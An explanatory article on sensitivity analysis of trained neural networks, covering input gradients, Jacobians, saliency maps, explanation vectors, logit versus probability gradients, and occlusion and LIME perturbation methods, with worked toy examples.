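# Sensitivity analysis of neural networks with input gradients and input perturbations

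## What sensitivity analysis asks of a trained network

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its inputs. The model can be anything that turns numbers into other numbers, such as a climate simulation, a cost forecast, or a neural network.

Uncertainty analysis is closely related to sensitivity analysis but stops one step earlier. Suppose an electricity company forecasts tomorrow's demand from a weather forecast that could be off by three degrees, and nobody knows yet whether a strike will close the factories. An uncertainty analysis estimates the resulting spread of demand forecasts. A sensitivity analysis then works out how much of that spread comes from the weather and how much from the strike. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, recommend doing the two in that order,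 since nobody can divide an uncertainty before estimating it. They also complain that most modellers confuse the two. In economics, "sensitivity analysis" often means checking whether a conclusion survives different modelling choices, which is actually uncertainty analysis.

*Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) defines the field more loosely, as the study of how inputs influence outputs, with no mention of uncertainty. Much of the work on neural networks fits only this definition. For example, a researcher who measures how a pixel affects an image classifier usually knows the pixel's value exactly. Both definitions involve sensitivity, meaning how much an output changes when an input changes. There are many ways to measure sensitivity, and they can give very different results, so a claim that a network is "sensitive"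 to something means little until one knows the measure.

### A trained network is a fixed function

A neural network consists of layers of small units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values that reach it by its weights, adds the products together, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function $\phi$:

$$y = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without a nonlinearity like this, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Each input would then have the same effect on the output at every point, and sensitivity analysis would need only one number per input.

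Training adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network is then a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input, unless it includes deliberate randomness. Training and sensitivity analysis are easy to confuse because both rely on derivatives. Training uses them to calculate how the error would change if the weights changed, while input sensitivity analysis keeps the weights fixed and varies the input.

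*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), which describes a software package of the same name, gives the example of a network trained on data from July 2007 to November 2012 to predict Madrid's daily electricity demand. Its two inputs are the day's mean temperature and an index of how far the day counts as a working day, which is close to 1 on a Wednesday and lower at weekends. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning.

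A toy network with the same general shape needs only three neurons between input and output. The numbers are invented. With $T$ for the temperature in °C and $w$ for the working-day index:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(16 - T), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(T - 22), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(w)$$

$$\text{demand} = 20 + h_1 + 2h_2 + 50h_3$$

On a Wednesday at 10 °C, the three neurons output 6, 0 and 1, so the prediction is 20 + 6 + 0 + 50 = 76 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At 30 °C they output 0, 8 and 1, and the prediction is 86 GWh. Between 16 and 22 °C, the prediction is 70 GWh.

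A network that classifies has one output for each class. The raw score for a class is its logit, and a final step, softmax, turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An analyst has to decide whether to measure the sensitivity of a logit or of a probability, because a change to the input can alter a class's probability without changing its logit. For example, if the logits for "cat", "dog" and a third class are 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the input changes so that only the "dog" logit rises, from 1 to 2, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.47.

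### Convolutional networks

Connecting every neuron to every pixel quickly leads to a large number of weights. A single neuron needs 10,000 for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. A convolutional neural network (CNN) avoids this with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, that slides across the image. At each position, it uses the same 25 weights to compute a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. These sums form a feature map, which has large values where the image matches the filter's pattern.

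A filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Applied to a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, it produces the feature map 0, 9, 0, 0, where the 9 marks the edge between dark and bright. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces a feature map, also called a channel. Each filter in the next layer usually covers all of these channels.

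A pooling layer often sits between convolutional layers and shrinks the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so with blocks of two, the values 0, 9, 0, 0 become 9, 0. Later layers are insensitive to a slight change in the 0 beside the 9, because the 9 is still the larger of the two. The last layers typically connect every neuron to every value, as in the toy network, and produce the logits.

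*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a network of this type. It has five convolutional layers, was trained on 1.2 million images, and outputs 1,000 logits, one for each class. It is much larger than the toy demand model, but once trained it is also a fixed function.

### Three questions under one name

How sensitive is predicted demand to temperature? There are at least three things this could mean.

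It could mean the effect of a small change on one particular day, measured by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input at that data point. In the toy network, this derivative is −1 GWh per degree at 10 °C, since a slightly warmer winter day needs less heating, and +2 at 30 °C. Pizarroso and colleagues found the same change of sign in their Madrid network. When the input is an image, a picture showing the size of the derivative for each pixel is called a saliency map.

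Or it could mean the effect of a large change, such as a heatwave. A derivative is the slope of a straight line, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that relying on it assumes the model is roughly linear near the chosen point. A change that goes beyond this roughly linear region is a finite perturbation. The only safe way to learn its effect is to make the change and run the network again. Occlusion does this by covering part of an image and recording the change in the output. The table compares the two approaches for a rise of 10 degrees on a Wednesday.

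| Starting temperature | Predicted demand (GWh) | Derivative (GWh per °C) | Change for +10 °C according to the derivative | Actual change for +10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 76 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 19 °C | 70 | 0 | 0 | +14 |
| 30 °C | 86 | +2 | +20 | +20 |

At 30 °C, the derivative gives the exact effect of a small temperature change, because the toy network is a straight line from 22 °C upwards. At 19 °C the derivative is zero, so someone who looked only at it would wrongly conclude that temperature plays no part in the prediction.

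Both of these are local sensitivity because they start from one data point, though some authors reserve "local" for small changes. The remaining question is global. It is how much of the variation in predicted demand comes from temperature, and how much from the day of the week, across all the days that could plausibly occur. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to draw inputs at random, run the model on each draw, treat the spread of outputs as the uncertainty, and give each input a number for its part in that spread. The best-known such number is the Sobol index, a share of the output's variance.

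This takes a few lines of arithmetic for the toy network. If the temperature is 10, 19 or 30 °C with equal probability, the temperature terms add 6, 0 or 16 GWh, with a variance of 43.6. If the index is 1 on five days of the week and 0.8 on the other two, the working-day term adds 50 or 40 GWh, with a variance of 20.4. Because the network adds the terms and the index is independent of the temperature, the variances add too, and temperature accounts for 68% of the total.

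If the same network is used in a milder city, where the temperature is 14, 18 or 22 °C, temperature's share drops to 4%, even though the network's weights have not changed. Global sensitivity depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs, so a reported value is incomplete without that distribution. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that local methods need no such distribution, but their results hold only at the chosen input point.

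Derivatives can also mislead when inputs have different scales. The working-day index changes by only 0.2, but its derivative is 50 GWh per unit, at least 25 times the size of any derivative for temperature, which makes the index look like the dominant input. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise putting the inputs on a common scale first.

Saltelli and colleagues give a geometric reason not to approach the global question by changing one input at a time from some typical day. If the possible inputs form a cube with the typical day at its centre, moving along one axis at a time never reaches the corners, and every point it reaches lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube with three inputs and a quarter of one percent with ten. The fraction keeps shrinking as inputs are added, and a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 inputs.

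That argument works well for a simulation based on physical laws, where the analyst has some reason to trust the model throughout the cube. It is weaker for a trained network. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that the inputs in training data usually depend on each other, which leaves large regions with little or no data, and the network's predictions there need not correspond to anything real. Most of the cube of possible images, for example, is coloured static. "All plausible inputs" therefore cannot just mean every combination of values, and deciding what it does mean is a large part of the work. An input unlike those in the training data is called an off-distribution input. Local methods can involve such inputs too. For example, a photograph with a grey square pasted over it may be off-distribution.

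"Input" can also mean more than the data. Scholbeck and colleagues treat the whole machine learning process as a chain of functions. One of these takes training settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and returns an estimate of the network's error on new data. An analyst can ask the same three questions about that function, though each evaluation requires a full training run.

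### How two fields came to share a term

*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) suggests that sensitivity analysis began in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables with a nonlinear relationship. Computers later made it practical to run a model on thousands of random inputs. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published his division of the variance in 1993, and a community devoted to global methods formed towards the end of that decade. According to the same paper, however, local methods still dominate in practically every discipline.

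*Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Schönhof, Werner and colleagues, 2021) traces sensitivity analysis of neural networks to the 1960s, when researchers first studied how disturbing the weights or inputs of a learning system led to misclassification. By the 1990s, the aim was often to make networks smaller. Jacek Zurada and his co-workers looked for inputs that a network could do without, so that they could train a smaller network without them. *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* (Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada, 1995) is part of this work. In ecology, Yannis Dimopoulos, Sovan Lek and others used partial derivatives to see how a network's output depended on each variable, and Lek's "profile" method varied one variable across its range while holding the others at fixed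 values.

These researchers mostly wanted to know how much each input mattered across the whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, objected that this does not explain any single decision, and proposed using the gradient of the class probability at the data point instead. One of their examples separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Petal size matters for both, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. A list of important variables would include petal size but not the direction of its effect. Their classifiers were not neural networks, but the method applies to any classifier with a usable gradient. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to large image networks in 2013, taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability.

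Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning developed largely apart from the older field of sensitivity analysis and reinvented some of its tools under new names. Machine learning did adopt the term "sensitivity analysis", which they note is used much more for neural networks than for other machine-learning models. Its meaning also narrowed. Schönhof and colleagues, writing for engineers, define sensitivity analysis of a network as the square of the partial derivative for each input, a local measure that involves no probability distribution. A statistician would probably expect the term to mean dividing the output's variance among the inputs.

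## The gradient at a data point

In work on neural networks, sensitivity usually means a derivative. A derivative describes only very small changes around one input, but it describes them exactly, and computing it takes little more time than running the network.

Pick one output $y$ of a trained network and a data point $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of that output with respect to every input, at that point:

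$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, y = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

Each entry is the rate at which $y$ changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay where they are. A network with several outputs has an input gradient for each of them. The Jacobian is the matrix that has these gradients as its rows, so its entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is $\partial y_k / \partial x_i$. (Some authors, including Pizarroso and colleagues, write it the other way round, with a row for each input.)

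### A network worked by hand

This network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3), \quad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

At the point (1, 1), the sum inside the first neuron is 2 − 1 = 1 and the sum inside the second is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. ReLU keeps the 1 and replaces the −1 with zero, so $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 3$.

We can find the gradient by following each input to the output. When $x_1$ rises a little, $h_1$ rises twice as fast, and $y$ rises three times as fast as $h_1$, so the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is 3 × 2 = 6. The path through $h_2$ has no effect here because the sum inside that neuron would have to rise by a whole unit before $h_2$ left zero. The same reasoning gives 3 × (−1) = −3 for $x_2$, so the input gradient is (6, −3). As a check, raising $x_1$ to 1.1 gives $y$ = 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, an increase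 of 6 × 0.1.

Other points give other gradients:

| Point | Sums inside the neurons | Neurons switched on | $y$ | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, −1 | $h_1$ | 3 | (6, −3) |
| (2, 2) | 2, 1 | both | 4 | (4, −5) |
| (1, 3) | −1, 1 | $h_2$ | −2 | (−2, −2) |
| (0, 1) | −1, −2 | neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

The plane has four regions, one for each combination of on and off neurons. Within each region the network is exactly linear, so the gradient is constant. At (1, 1) the output is twice as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, while at (2, 2) it is more sensitive to $x_2$. A deep ReLU network has the same structure with far more regions. A small step across a border between regions can change the gradient abruptly while barely changing the prediction, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs.

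Strictly, the derivative does not exist on a border. At (2, 1), the sum inside the second neuron is exactly zero. If $x_1$ increases from there, $y$ rises by 4 per unit, and if $x_1$ decreases, $y$ falls by 6 per unit. Software still has to return a value, and a common convention, used by Hanada (2026) in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, is to set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ at (2, 1) is then reported as 6. Sums that are exactly zero are uncommon in practice, so the convention seldom matters.

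### The chain rule in matrix form

Following paths one at a time soon becomes hopeless, because the number of paths multiplies with every layer. Matrices do the bookkeeping. Suppose layer $\ell$ receives the values $h^{(\ell-1)}$, computes the sums $z^{(\ell)} = W_\ell h^{(\ell-1)} + b_\ell$ and applies its activation function to each. A small change in what it receives changes the sums by $W_\ell$ times that change. The activation function then multiplies the change in each sum by its own slope at that sum. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, puts these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix $D_\ell$ with zeros everywhere else, so that the Jacobian of the layer is $D_\ell W_\ell$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product over its layers:

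$$J = (D_L W_L)(D_{L-1} W_{L-1}) \cdots (D_1 W_1)$$

The last layer of the small network has no activation function, so its $D$ drops out. At (1, 1) the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the middle matrix changes because it records which neurons are on. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, it would hold slopes between 0 and 1. The biases do not appear in the product, but they affect it by helping to determine where each neuron switches on.

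Some older measures of importance use only the weights. Pizarroso and colleagues describe one, Olden's method, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. For the small network, it gives 4 and −5 at every data point. These values match the gradient at (2, 2), where both neurons are on, but not at the other three points in the table.

### Why one backward pass is enough

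The grouping of multiplications in a matrix product doesn't affect the result, but it can greatly change the number of multiplications needed. Suppose a network has 120,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and one output. Starting from the output, the first step multiplies a row of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which gives another row of 1,000 numbers. The next step turns that row into the input gradient, which has 120,000 numbers. The two steps take about 121 million multiplications, the same as running the network forwards. Starting from the input means multiplying two large matrices together first, which takes about 120 billion.

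A backward pass, or backpropagation, works from the output towards the input. It takes little compute because it computes only one number per neuron, the derivative of the chosen output with respect to that neuron. That number already accounts for every path from the neuron to the output, so the paths don't have to be traced again for each input. Nudging each input and rerunning the network would take 120,000 extra runs. A backward pass covers only one output, so the full Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 classes takes 1,000 passes, though most questions concern just one or two classes.

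Simonyan and colleagues give the rule for passing derivatives back through each type of layer in a convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies its flipped filter to the derivatives from the layer above. A ReLU layer passes a derivative back unchanged if the corresponding input was positive, and otherwise replaces it with zero. A max-pooling layer passes the whole derivative to the largest value in each block and zero to the rest.

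The row of pixels 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 from the earlier example illustrates this. The filter with weights −1 and +1 produced the feature map 0, 9, 0, 0, and max pooling reduced it to 9, 0. Suppose a logit rises by 2 for each unit increase in the pooled 9 and does not depend on the pooled 0. Backpropagation through the pooling step assigns a derivative of 2 to the 9 in the feature map and zero to its neighbour. The 9 was the third pixel minus the second, so the derivative is +2 for the third pixel, −2 for the second, and zero for the others. The gradient is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge, even though the fourth and fifth pixels are as bright as the third.

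A different ReLU rule produces a different kind of picture. Simonyan and colleagues compare the backward pass with the deconvolutional network of Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, an earlier method for visualising what a layer responds to, and find that the two are equivalent except at ReLU. There, the deconvolutional network discards a returning signal if it is negative, regardless of the layer's input on the forward pass. In the small network, this rule would keep the signal of 3 that returns to $h_1$ and discard the −2 that returns to $h_2$, giving (6, −3) at every point in the plane, including (0, 1), where the true gradient is zero.

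### Saliency maps

The argument that Simonyan and colleagues give for using the gradient to explain an image classifier starts with a classifier that needs no explanation. If the logit for a class were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near a particular image $I_0$ it is close to one. This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the logit $S_c$ for class $c$:

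$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues say the weights show which pixels need to change the least to affect the score the most.

The expansion is only reliable near the data point. For the small network at (1, 1), it gives $y \approx 3 + 6(x_1 - 1) - 3(x_2 - 1)$, which simplifies to $6x_1 - 3x_2$. This is exact throughout the region where only the first neuron is on. At (2, 2), which is outside that region, the expansion gives 6, but the network's output is 4.

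"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" turns the gradient into a picture by taking the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the method keeps the largest absolute value. It also averages the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. The maps in the paper are mostly bright around the object, though raw gradient maps tend to be speckled with noise.

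To test whether the bright pixels lie on the object, they entered the 2013 ImageNet competition for drawing a box around it. For each of the network's five most likely classes, they took the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program used the colours of these samples to divide the image into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object. They added the segmentation step because a saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

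The network got all five boxes wrong on 46.4% of the test images. The winner had an error of 29.9%, but unlike their network, it was trained on images with boxes already drawn. Their entry from the year before, a fully supervised system of an older type, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

This is a good result for a network trained only on class labels, and some of the errors were not caused by the maps. A box counts only if its class is also right, and the network left the correct class out of its five guesses for 17.7% of the images in a separate validation set. But the segmentation program also contributed to this result, and the paper does not report how well it would have done with a cruder starting point, such as the centre of the image. The test supports the claim that large derivatives tend to fall on the object, but it does not show that the network classified the image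 because of those pixels.

### Explanation vectors

Baehrens and colleagues call the gradient of the class probability an explanation vector. With two classes, they take the gradient for the positive class, so a positive entry means that a small increase in that feature makes the positive class more likely. With more than two classes, they differentiate the probability that the label is *not* the predicted one, so a positive entry means that a small increase in that feature makes the predicted class less likely.

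Baehrens and colleagues' most informative experiment used results from the Ames test, which measures whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. They had results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by how many times it contained each of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a classifier (a Gaussian process, not a neural network) on 2,000 of the compounds and computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations and five protect against them. Nine of the ten had positive gradients, and the exception was a substructure that very few of the compounds contained. All five protective substructures had negative gradients. When they ranked all 142 substructures by average gradient, the nine came near the top and the five had a mean rank of 138.

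The averages also hid an exception for steroids. Epoxides, one of the ten groups, generally make a compound mutagenic, but toxicologists had known since 1983 that they do not have this effect on steroids. For almost all the steroids with an epoxide, the derivative was just below zero.

This is better evidence than a plausible-looking heatmap because there was a known answer to compare against. However, the derivative describes a very small change, and a molecule cannot gain a hundredth of an epoxide. The derivative is therefore useful only if the model behaves similarly over the addition of a whole epoxide.

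Baehrens and colleagues also ran into that problem with handwritten digits. Moving an image of a 2 along its explanation vector often added the strokes needed for the classifier to label it an 8, but some 8s never became 2s when moved along theirs. They suspect that these 8s lay deep inside the cluster of 8s. They had also kept moving in the original direction instead of recomputing the gradient at each step, so that direction may no longer have led toward the 2s.

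An input can matter and still have a derivative of zero, as in the demand model at 19 °C. The same thing happens when one class occupies the middle of a line and another class lies on both sides of it. The probability of the middle class peaks at its centre, so the gradient there is zero. Baehrens and colleagues suggest looking at the second derivatives here, which show which direction matters but cannot give it a sign. Where the probability is completely flat, the second derivatives are zero too.

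### Sign, units and scale

People who report "the gradient" have often processed it first, and the processing can change the conclusion.

For the small network at (1, 1), the signed gradient is (6, −3). Its absolute values are (6, 3), which split the sensitivity into 67% and 33%. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) squares the derivatives before turning them into percentages, which gives 80% and 20%. All of these correctly describe the same gradient. Squares and absolute values prevent positive and negative derivatives from cancelling when averaged over many data points, but they lose the direction of the effect. In the row of pixels above, a saliency map would show the −2 and the +2 as equally bright.

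Taking the largest of the three colour derivatives is a similar choice. Under this rule, used by Simonyan and colleagues, a pixel with derivatives of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 ranks above one with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, but it ranks below if the three derivatives are added instead.

Rescaling every gradient to the same length can also mislead. Baehrens and colleagues found that near the edge of the training data, some of their explanation vectors pointed away from the class they should have pointed towards. These vectors were too short to see in a plot at true scale, but they looked as important as the rest when every arrow was drawn at the same length.

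The derivatives also depend on the units of the inputs, as the working-day index in the demand model showed. The usual way to put inputs on a common scale is to divide each one by its standard deviation, so that the derivative describes the effect of a typical variation instead of one unit. But this makes the answer depend on the data. If $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $x_2$ has one of 2, the derivatives at (1, 1) change from 6 and −3 to 0.6 and −6, which reverses their order by magnitude. No scale is neutral, but the choice matters less for pixels than for most inputs because they all share the same units.

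Shifting the inputs by a constant, unlike rescaling them, does not change the gradient if the network's predictions stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same weights and the same predictions. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical, but multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, gives different maps.

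### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues differentiate a logit, and Baehrens and colleagues differentiate a probability. For a network that ends in softmax, the derivatives that Hanada works out lead to this relation between the two:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \left( \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \right)$$

The gradient of a class's probability therefore depends on the gradients of all the logits. With two classes it simplifies to

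$$\nabla p_1 = p_1(1 - p_1)\,(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A confident prediction therefore has a tiny probability gradient even if the logits are very sensitive to the input. This doesn't affect a single two-class map, because the factor is the same for every pixel and rescaling the brightness removes it. It does affect comparisons and averages over images. If the logit gradients are equal, an image at $p = 0.5$ has about 250 times the weight of one at $p = 0.999$.

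Logit gradients avoid this shrinkage, but the model's probabilities do not uniquely determine them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) note in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function $g(\mathbf{x})$ to every logit therefore adds $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input.

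For example, let the output $y$ of the small network be the logit for "cat", and let the logit for "dog" always be 0. At (1, 1) the probability of "cat" is 0.95 and the gradient of its logit is (6, −3). Adding $10x_2 - 6x_1$ to both logits leaves the probabilities the same everywhere, but changes the gradient of the "cat" logit at (1, 1) to (0, 7), so $x_1$ appears to have no effect. The gradient of the probability of "cat" there is about (0.27, −0.14) in both networks.

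*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier using Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients inside the network. When the network was altered without changing its probabilities, the logit-based heatmap for a picture with a football changed radically, while the probability-based one stayed the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit gradient is meaningless on its own. This is mathematically correct, but they also ask why logit gradients from ordinary networks look so sensible. They hypothesize that training makes each logit behave a little like a measure of how typical the image is of its class, although the training objective doesn't require this. To test this, they trained a network on small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term in the objective that encouraged this behaviour.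 The gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a clear saliency map may show more about what typical images look like than about how the network tells classes apart.

The logit is also a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know what affects the evidence for one class separately from the others. A network can assign a higher probability to "cat" simply because the image looks less like the other classes. For this reason, when Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to generate an image that a network would score highly for a class, they expected that maximising the probability would work poorly, and they found that it did.

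The difference between two classes' logits is a good choice for explaining why the network prefers one class to the other. Adding $g$ to both logits doesn't change the difference, and its gradient has no factor of $p(1-p)$. In the example, the gradient is (6, −3) before and after the change. This method requires choosing a class for comparison, and with 1,000 classes the choice may not be obvious. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist in which authors state which output they differentiated and whether they took absolute values or rescaled the result.

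### Software and current uses

Few people now write out the matrix product by hand, because libraries such as PyTorch record the operations of the forward pass and apply the chain rule to them. The user runs the network on an input, chooses one output value, and computes its derivative with respect to the input while holding the weights fixed. Horel and colleagues point out that any library that can train a network can also compute this derivative, since training needs derivatives too. The R package by Pizarroso and colleagues multiplies the matrices explicitly for the types of network it supports and offers a numerical method for the rest.

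Speed is a large part of the gradient's appeal. Horel and colleagues trained a network with 23 inputs to predict credit card defaults, then computed the importance of every input over 25,000 customers in half a second. LIME, which fits a separate simple model around each prediction, took six hours. The two rankings had similar inputs at the top.

Jacobians have uses besides ranking inputs. Moon computes them between the inputs and the hidden neurons to find which neurons respond most to a small change. Hanada mentions attacks that use the gradient to make a classifier mislabel its input. One of these, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of its derivative. In the small network, adding 0.1 to $x_1$ and subtracting 0.1 from $x_2$ raises the output from 3 to 3.9. An image has thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see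 can together change the label.

Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a network's output changes no prediction by more than 0.01 but can change the derivative by as much as 10. Pizarroso and colleagues' claim that a network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives regardless of its structure or how it was trained therefore needs qualification. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point about the training loss, whose gradients can differ greatly between two models even when its values do not. Good predictions on test data therefore don't show that a network's gradients are close to those of the process it models.

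## Changing the input and observing the output

The gradient predicts the effect of a small change without making it. The alternative is to make the change, run the network again and compare the two outputs. If one input $x_i$ changes by $\delta$ and the others stay where they are, the output $f$ changes by

$$\Delta_i(\delta) = f(\mathbf{x} + \delta\,\mathbf{e}_i) - f(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Dividing by $\delta$ gives the change per unit, and the partial derivative is the limit of this ratio as $\delta$ shrinks to zero.

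For the small network at (1, 1), the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 6. The table compares its predictions with the actual changes.

| Change in $x_1$ | New output | Actual change in $y$ | Change according to the gradient | Actual change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 6 | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| +1 | 9 | +6 | +6 | 6 |
| +2 | 13 | +10 | +12 | 5 |
| +4 | 21 | +18 | +24 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | −6 | 3 |

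The gradient predicts the change in output exactly for input increases of up to 1. Beyond that, $h_2$ switches on and reduces the output by 2 for each further unit of input, so an increase of 2 raises the output by 10 instead of 12. When the input decreases, $h_1$ switches off halfway through the change and the output stops falling.

These larger steps are finite perturbations. The step size at which the gradient stops predicting the effect accurately depends on the data point. At (2, 2), both neurons are already on, and the gradient exactly predicts the effect of raising $x_1$ by 2. A step can also be too small. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to an input of 1 leaves it at 1, and the measured effect is zero.

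### Covering part of an image

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changing each in turn takes 150,528 forward passes, whereas computing the gradient takes one backward pass. At 1,000 forward passes a second, one image would take two and a half minutes, and most of the measured changes would be close to zero because one colour value of one pixel rarely matters. It makes more sense to change a whole region at once.

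Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier responds to the object in a photograph or to its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the photograph, ran their eight-layer network again at each position, and recorded the most probable class and the probability of the correct class. They also recorded the total activity in one feature map of the fifth layer, choosing the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

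One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable class became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classification depended on an Afghan hound. A strong response inside a network therefore does not guarantee a strong influence on its output.

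Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects. Three photographs can't establish that for all images, but the "tennis ball" prediction is reassuring. The ball was still visible, so the grey square doesn't seem to have simply made the classifier's output arbitrary.

They also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the network's features changed in the same directions for each dog. On their scale, where 0 means complete agreement, covering an eye or the nose gave scores between 0.067 and 0.079 in the fifth layer, compared with 0.107 for random regions. By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared.

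Sarpong and Commey write the sensitivity to a patch $p$ as the original output minus the output with the patch covered:

$$\phi_p = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

A positive value means that covering the patch lowers the score. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 positions in each direction, which requires 625 runs in total. Bau (2024) also says in *Salience Maps*, a chapter of course notes, that the method takes hundreds of runs per image, and gives this as the reason researchers turned to gradient methods.

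### Size, number and fill

The analyst has to choose the size of the square. A square 16 pixels wide covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image and may leave enough of a dog's face to recognise. A square 64 pixels wide covers 8% and may hide both the face and the ball, in which case the analyst cannot tell which of them mattered.

Covering one region at a time can also miss features that appear twice in an image. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each dog produces a value of 9 inside the network, and the "dog" logit is the larger of the two values. Covering either dog leaves the logit at 9, so occlusion gives both dogs a score of zero, even though covering both would lower the logit to 0.

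LIME, the slow method in the credit card comparison, covers many regions at once. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes the version for images. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes about 1,000 copies, each with a random selection of patches covered, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which patches are covered. Copies closer to the original get more weight. If the four possible versions of the two-dog photograph are weighted equally, their logits are 9, 9, 9 and 0, and the regression assigns 4.5 to each dog. This is more sensible than zero, but it is an average over combinations, and no single change to the photograph moves the logit by 4.5.

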